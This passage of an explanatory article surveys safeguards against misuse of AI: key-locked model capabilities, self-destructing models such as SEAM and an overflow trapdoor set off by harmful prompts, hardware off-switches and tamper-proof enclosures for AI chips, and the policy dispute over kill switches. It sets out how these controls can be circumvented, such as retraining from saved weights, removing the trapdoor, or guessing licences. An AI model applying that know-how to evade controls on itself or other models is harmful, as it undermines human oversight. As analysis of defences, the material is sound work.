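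The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version showed no improvement in it. In a separate test, they taught the larger model to follow instructions. An automated judge preferred its answers over 85% of the time with the key and about 15% without it. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. The researchers also made a version with three keys. The first unlocked German, the second added Turkish, and the third added Spanish.

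Training the second arrangement can add as little as 5% to the original training cost, and the public version needed about 6% more training steps to reach the same quality as an ordinary model. The key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 266 kilobytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for the usual kind of add-on that gives a model new abilities.

To test the lock, the researchers fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies. It learned those but recalled none of the other half, just like a model that had never seen any of the biographies. They contrast this result with password-locked models, which a little retraining can unlock. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experiments with password-locked models mostly hid skills, while this one hid unrelated facts. A more convincing test would lock a skill such as programming and check whether fine-tuning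 on examples of good code restores it.

El Feghali and colleagues also tried incomplete keys. Accuracy stayed near zero until they used more than 90% of the key, so an attacker can't easily tell whether a guess is getting closer. But they have no mathematical proof that the method is secure. Fine-tuning leaves statistical traces that partly reveal which parameters the key moves, and the models they tested are far smaller than any with dangerous abilities.

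Better training also wouldn't protect a published model if its key leaked. A provider can cancel a leaked API key, but nobody can cancel the key to weights that people have already downloaded, so one careless or dishonest key holder could unlock every copy.

### Models that fail when someone retrains or misuses them

In models that researchers call self-destructing, the trigger is harmful retraining or a harmful request rather than a wrong code, so there are no failed authentication attempts to count.

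#### Resisting harmful retraining

Henderson and colleagues introduced the term "self-destructing models" in 2022. Their method, task blocking, searches for weights that are easy to fine-tune for acceptable tasks but hard to fine-tune for a harmful one. They called the work a first step and left larger models and stronger attackers for later research.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that models of this kind remain vulnerable to more intensive retraining. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful retraining damage the whole model.

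SEAM relies on gradients. For a given set of examples, the gradient is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Call the gradient for harmful examples g and the gradient for ordinary tasks b, and suppose that an attacker takes a small training step of size η on the harmful examples. The error on ordinary tasks then changes by approximately

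−η × |g| × |b| × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, cos φ is positive and the error on ordinary tasks falls. SEAM trains the model so that they point in opposite directions. Then cos φ is negative, and every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

SEAM also pushes the model away from harmful answers in advance, so that an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. A third part of the training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps it stable. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples.

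The table shows one experiment, in which the attacker's examples came from categories of harm that SEAM had not covered. A classifier scored how harmful the answers were, and general ability is the average score on four standard tests. Both scores are out of 100.

| | Harmfulness, ordinary model | Ability, ordinary model | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
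| After mild retraining | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| After intensive retraining | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

After intensive retraining, the SEAM model was close to guessing at random on some tests. After mild retraining, it was much less harmful than the ordinary model, but it narrowly met the definition of "compromised" that the researchers used in another experiment, which required harmfulness above 10 and ability above 30.

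The SEAM model could still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks. After such fine-tuning, it scored 94.4% on judging whether film reviews were positive, compared with 94.0% for the ordinary model, and 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with 18.8%. A hospital could therefore probably still adapt the model to write letters in its house style.

The researchers report that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore, but the collapse affects only the copy that the attacker retrained. An attacker who kept the original file has lost some computing time and can try again, and its weights contain no record of the first attempt. SEAM therefore increases the computing time needed for misuse without limiting the number of attempts. The researchers haven't tested it on very large models, or against attackers who try to preserve the model's general abilities while teaching it one harmful task.

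Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) are working on the same idea in *CTRAP*. They simulate a step of harmful retraining and, according to Wang, Zhu and Wang, train the model to keep repeating a fixed word if someone later takes that step.

#### An overflow on harmful requests

*Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (Katz, Alon and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a model crash when it receives a harmful request. The method exploits the limited space in which computers store each number. In the format that many language models use, the largest possible number is about 3.39 × 10³⁸. If a calculation exceeds this limit, it overflows and the computer records the result as infinity. Later calculations turn the infinity into "not a number", and the model can no longer choose a sensible next word.

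The researchers built the trap by running 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts through a model and recording the numbers inside it. They looked for patterns that were strong for the harmful prompts and almost absent for the harmless ones. They then added very large weights to one small part of the model so that these patterns would produce two sets of numbers, each with a combined size of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Multiplying the two sets together reaches the limit. For a harmless prompt, the added weights contribute almost nothing.

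Some programs stop and show the user an error, while others repeat a single symbol, such as an exclamation mark.

The researchers tested ten models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They scored each trap by the share of harmful prompts that set it off minus the share of harmless ones that did. Every model scored above 0.97 out of 1. In tests with jailbreaks, the trap let through fewer harmful answers than the other defences on every model but one, and in most cases it reduced performance on ordinary questions only slightly. It adds no computation when the model runs.

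The very large weights made ordinary fine-tuning fail immediately, even on harmless data. This hinders attackers but also prevents legitimate users from adapting the model. Katz and colleagues concede that someone who has the weights and knows about the trap can find and remove it fairly easily. The trap is therefore better suited to models whose users can't access the weights. It also depends on the hardware, software and number format, and the researchers haven't tested it on models compressed into smaller formats.

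In one tested version, the model ran normally until a prompt contained a passcode such as "CRASH THE SYSTEM", which caused an overflow that stopped it. An owner could use this to check whether someone else's service is running a stolen copy. This mechanism is almost the opposite of an attempt limit, because the correct code stops the model and wrong codes do nothing. Anyone who learned the passcode could also use it to disrupt the service.

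Despite its name, the trap only stops one response and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can answer the next request. This makes false triggers tolerable. If the trap wrongly stopped one harmless request in 200, a programmer who sent 200 requests a day would lose about one response a day and could rephrase the question. If each trigger permanently disabled the model instead, the programmer would have a 63% chance of losing it on the first day.

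## Locks and self-destruct mechanisms built into AI chips

A thief can copy a file of weights in minutes, but running a large model takes many advanced AI accelerators, and copying those would take a chip factory. A lock in the chip could therefore stop a thief from running stolen weights, even unencrypted ones. It could also stop smuggled chips from working.

The main proposals would shut off a chip when it stops receiving permission to run or when someone tampers with the hardware. They don't count failed attempts, and only one variant depends on limiting guesses.

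### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a dead man's switch for future accelerators. An "off" command might never reach a stolen chip, because its new owner can disconnect it from the internet and shield it from radio signals, so the chip has to stop by itself when its permission runs out. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are spread across the chip, and each follows the same steps:

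1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authorizer, such as a national regulator.
4. If the authorizer approves, it signs the nonce with a private key and sends the result back as a licence.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the licence is genuine and matches the current nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
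6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

Each block does a simple job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip gives wrong results if a few blocks stop. An attacker would have to bypass thousands of blocks without disrupting their work, whereas finding one weakness is normally enough. On the most advanced chips, the circuits are also too small for most circuit-editing tools.

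Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would cover about 0.5% of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need about 400 million transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion.

More blocks also mean more parts that can fail. Suppose each block has a one in a million chance per year of locking by mistake. A chip with 10,000 essential blocks would then have about a 1% chance of failing each year, and a company with 100,000 such chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects chip makers to manage this risk as they do for other circuits they add.

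The design exists only on paper. Petrie gives calculations and a list of likely attacks, but no test chip.

### Guessing a licence

The main version needs no attempt limit, because an attacker would have to guess either the private key or a signature hundreds of bits long to forge a licence, which is as infeasible as guessing a random 128-bit key. The block can therefore reject any number of false licences, and a faulty network that garbles ten in a row can't lock it.

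The attacker could instead record a genuine licence and reuse it, but this works only if a block repeats an old nonce. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, using two licences per block every day, would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches any of the old ones would then be about 1 in 10²⁵.

An attacker gains nothing by trying to roll a security block back to an earlier state. The block loses its whole allowance when the power goes off, so restarting the chip only delays the attacker. The block also stores no secret that a laboratory could extract, because it checks licences with a public key, which can't be used to create them.

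The random numbers and the cryptography could still have weaknesses, so Petrie suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip. One kind builds its nonces from an identification number and a count of the licences it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, which are connections that a chip can make but not undo. Daily licences for five years would use 1,825 antifuses. An attacker can't turn this counter back but might stop it by cutting off the high voltage that writes to it. The block should therefore confirm that the count has gone up before it accepts a licence, just as a phone should record an attempt before it checks the PIN.

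#### The version without cryptography

Another kind of block avoids cryptography in case somebody finds a way to break it. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret random bits in the block, and the authorizer keeps a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of these bits, and a valid licence must contain them.

Every licence therefore reveals part of the secret. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, so an attacker who recorded them all would know at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. The attacker would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence and have to guess the rest. A fast circuit could try all 2²⁵ possibilities, about 34 million, in well under a minute, so Petrie adds a forced delay. At one second per guess, trying them all would take 388 days.

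This estimate applies to an attacker who keeps guessing at one typical nonce. If the block issues a new nonce after each failure, some nonces will require mostly bits that the attacker already knows. The attacker has a 1/2 chance of knowing each bit and otherwise a 1/2 chance of guessing it, so the chance of getting it right is 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. If generating the nonce and checking the licence each take one second, the attacker would need about 41 days on average.

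The block could keep the same nonce until a valid licence arrives, but it would have to store the nonce in non-volatile memory. Otherwise the attacker could get a new one by restarting the chip.

A limit of 1,000 failed attempts would reduce the attacker's chance of success to about 1 in 1,800. But it would require a permanent counter, and anyone who could send the block 1,000 false licences could lock it. The delay needs only a timer that the attacker can't speed up. A correct guess is also worth less here than on a phone, because it gives the attacker one licence for one block, and the other kinds of block on the chip would still not work.

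### Sealed enclosures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system called flexHEG. It would seal an AI chip, its memory and a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would monitor everything going in and out. It could, for example, let a developer prove that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing how it did so. It could also enforce rules, such as requiring a current licence for very large computations. The chip's owner or a group of governments could set the rules.

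Someone who opened the enclosure might be able to bypass the guarantee processor, so the device has sensors to detect tampering. One option is a mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure's walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance. When the sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign claims about the chip's work.

Wiping the keys protects any encrypted data and prevents the chip from signing false claims. But the chip can still calculate, so it remains useful to a thief who only wants a working accelerator. Petrie and colleagues therefore include an optional second response, in which the device also blows many microscopic fuses on the chip, making it permanently unusable.

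Petrie and Aarne note that if an enclosure is meant to help check how somebody has used the chips, it only needs to show signs of tampering that inspectors can find later. Permanently disabling the chips matters when a rule has to hold even against an owner who openly decides to break it.

#### No remote trigger

Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper sensors and the destructive response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. If the guarantee processor could blow the fuses, one flaw in its software might allow a hacker to destroy every chip in a data centre over the network. With the two separated, a saboteur would have to interfere with each enclosure in person.

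The guarantee processor can also stop a chip without damaging it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block any chip that misses a regular software update, such as one due every three months. The chip could presumably work again once updated, whereas a chip with blown fuses is permanently unusable.

#### Cooling, repairs and false alarms

An AI accelerator is harder to seal than a bank's security module because it produces much more heat, up to 1,200 watts for one recent Nvidia chip. The accelerator's enclosure has to let cooling air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in.

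A larger enclosure around many accelerators would be quicker to design, but a technician couldn't open it to repair one of them. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with 72 would have a 97% chance of at least one failure. The owner would need spare accelerators inside, and an attacker who defeated one enclosure would get all 72.

False alarms could be expensive. If a knock or a temperature change set off 0.1% of enclosures each year, the owner of 100,000 individually sealed chips would lose 100 of them annually. At $30,000 each, the loss would be $3 million a year, before counting interrupted work. The cost would be much lower if the response only wiped keys and the manufacturer could inspect the chips and load new keys.

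An enclosure that derives its key from its own physical properties doesn't need a battery. But it may take seconds to produce the key, while an attack may require a response within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors. The enclosure disables a stolen accelerator only if the key protects something the accelerator can't work without, such as its built-in software. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy of that software, the protection could become useless on every chip.

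#### What exists so far

In 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four small security devices with the highest American rating for physical protection. Petrie and Aarne knew of no publicly reported break of these devices, but thought governments could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

The full flexHEG system for AI accelerators is a proposal. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail, which could help verify what kind of work the accelerator is doing, but the prototype is far from a sealed chip that disables itself. They estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer began work. Equipment added to existing accelerators could arrive sooner but would be easier to remove.

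### Tests with explosives

One researcher has destroyed graphics processors to see whether this could serve as a tamper response. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Florentine F, 2025), a talk at a security conference in Las Vegas, argues that destruction gives stronger protection than erasing keys. A laboratory can sometimes recover traces of an erased key, but it can't easily examine a pulverised chip.

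The tests used Nvidia's P100, an older data-centre processor, and licensed specialists handled the explosives. Four of the eight listed set-ups destroyed the chip. One knocked it loose with no reported destruction, one left it intact, and two were ineffective or had unclear results.

The results don't support Florentine F's claim that the method is reliable and "suitable for immediate deployment", provided that the charge is in the right position. They show that an explosion can destroy a chip, but the list gives only one outcome for each set-up. To be 95% confident that a set-up fails less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row. The tests also didn't connect the explosives to a tamper sensor, so they didn't measure missed attacks or false alarms.

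A false alarm could injure a technician as well as destroy a chip. Florentine F says that users would need permits, training and safe containment, and leaves developing certified containers to future work. Blowing fuses inside the chip would avoid most of these problems, though chip makers would have to build them in from the start.

### Failures that disable many chips at once

A false tamper alarm usually affects one enclosure, but a failure in the licensing system could stop every chip that depends on it.

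The worst case is losing the private key that signs licences. Nobody could then renew the chips' allowances once they ran out. The authorizer couldn't switch to a new key, because the matching public key is built into each chip's circuitry. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, protected by hardware security modules and strict physical access controls.

A thief who found a backup could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue one. Like splitting a recovery key into pieces, this can protect against theft and loss. However, if any three of five parties could approve a licence, any three could also stop every chip by refusing to sign.

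Using different keys for different batches of chips limits the damage further. If a million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, losing one batch's key would disable 50,000 chips instead of all of them.

A cut network connection would also prevent chips from getting new licences. Petrie proposes making each licence last long enough, perhaps several days, for the owner to restore contact another way. Satellite links could carry the nonces and licences, or a courier could bring them on a storage device. With 10,000 blocks and 128-bit nonces, each chip would send 160 kilobytes, so the nonces from 100,000 chips would fit on a 16-gigabyte memory stick. However, longer licences also give a thief more time to use a stolen chip.

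A power cut is harder to prepare for because a restart resets the allowances to zero, even if a licence had several days left. If a storm or an attack cut both the power and the network, every affected chip would need a new licence when the power came back, but the owner couldn't request one until the network was restored. Storing the allowance in permanent memory would solve this, but attackers could then try to restore an old allowance.

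The guarantee processor could be another common point of failure. If it required an update every three months and the governments that had to approve the updates stopped cooperating, all the chips could stop working within three months. A manufacturer could also have put a hidden flaw in the processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority result, so that a single faulty or compromised processor can't determine whether the chip runs.

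### The dispute over kill switches in exported chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, but smugglers and intermediaries can divert chips after a legal sale. Supporters of built-in controls want a safeguard that still works after the sale. Petrie and colleagues argue that automatic enforcement could also restrain terrorist groups that don't fear punishment and powerful states that can resist it. Petrie adds that governments might need to act quickly if a common way of developing AI turned out to be dangerous.

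In August 2025, Nvidia said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips had no kill switches and never should. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

Nvidia argues mainly that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. Its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so an attacker who gained control of such a switch could endanger lives. Nvidia compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence made people trust the technology less.

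Nvidia also objects that a kill switch would take control away from the chip's owner. It compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Owners can choose whether to use a phone's remote-wipe feature, but they couldn't remove a switch wired into a chip.

These objections are strongest against a secret switch that someone can operate remotely. FlexHEG's designers want an open design that outsiders can inspect, and their destructive response has no remote trigger. Also, the Clipper Chip was built to let the government read private messages, while an off-switch only needs to stop a chip from working. But the parking-brake comparison fits Petrie's licences well, because the authorizer can stop a customer's chips by refusing to renew their licences. Splitting the signing key among several parties makes this power harder to abuse but doesn't remove it.

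The consequences of a shutdown also depend on which chips have the switch. Stopping an accelerator that trains AI models usually costs money, while stopping one in a medical scanner could kill a patient. A rule that applied only to chips for large AI data centres would avoid some of the worst cases, although hospitals and emergency services may also rely on models that run there.

#### The Chip Security Act

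U.S. legislation has so far focused on finding diverted chips rather than disabling them. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill as a way to make export controls more effective. According to the bill's findings, better detection of smuggling could also allow looser export rules and larger shipments to partner countries (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025).

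A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported the vote and noted that the bill did not require a remote shutdown feature. In June, the bill's lead sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) states that it does not direct the government to require features that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside approved places. The amendment also exempts chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres.

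By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

In March 2026, a chip industry trade association that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this.

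Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on the customer's servers that collects data without changing anything and already covers more than 100,000 processors. The software can help show where a chip is, but a smuggler can remove it by wiping the server, and the chip will keep working.

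Foster plans to go further in 2027. Infobae reports that his next bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.
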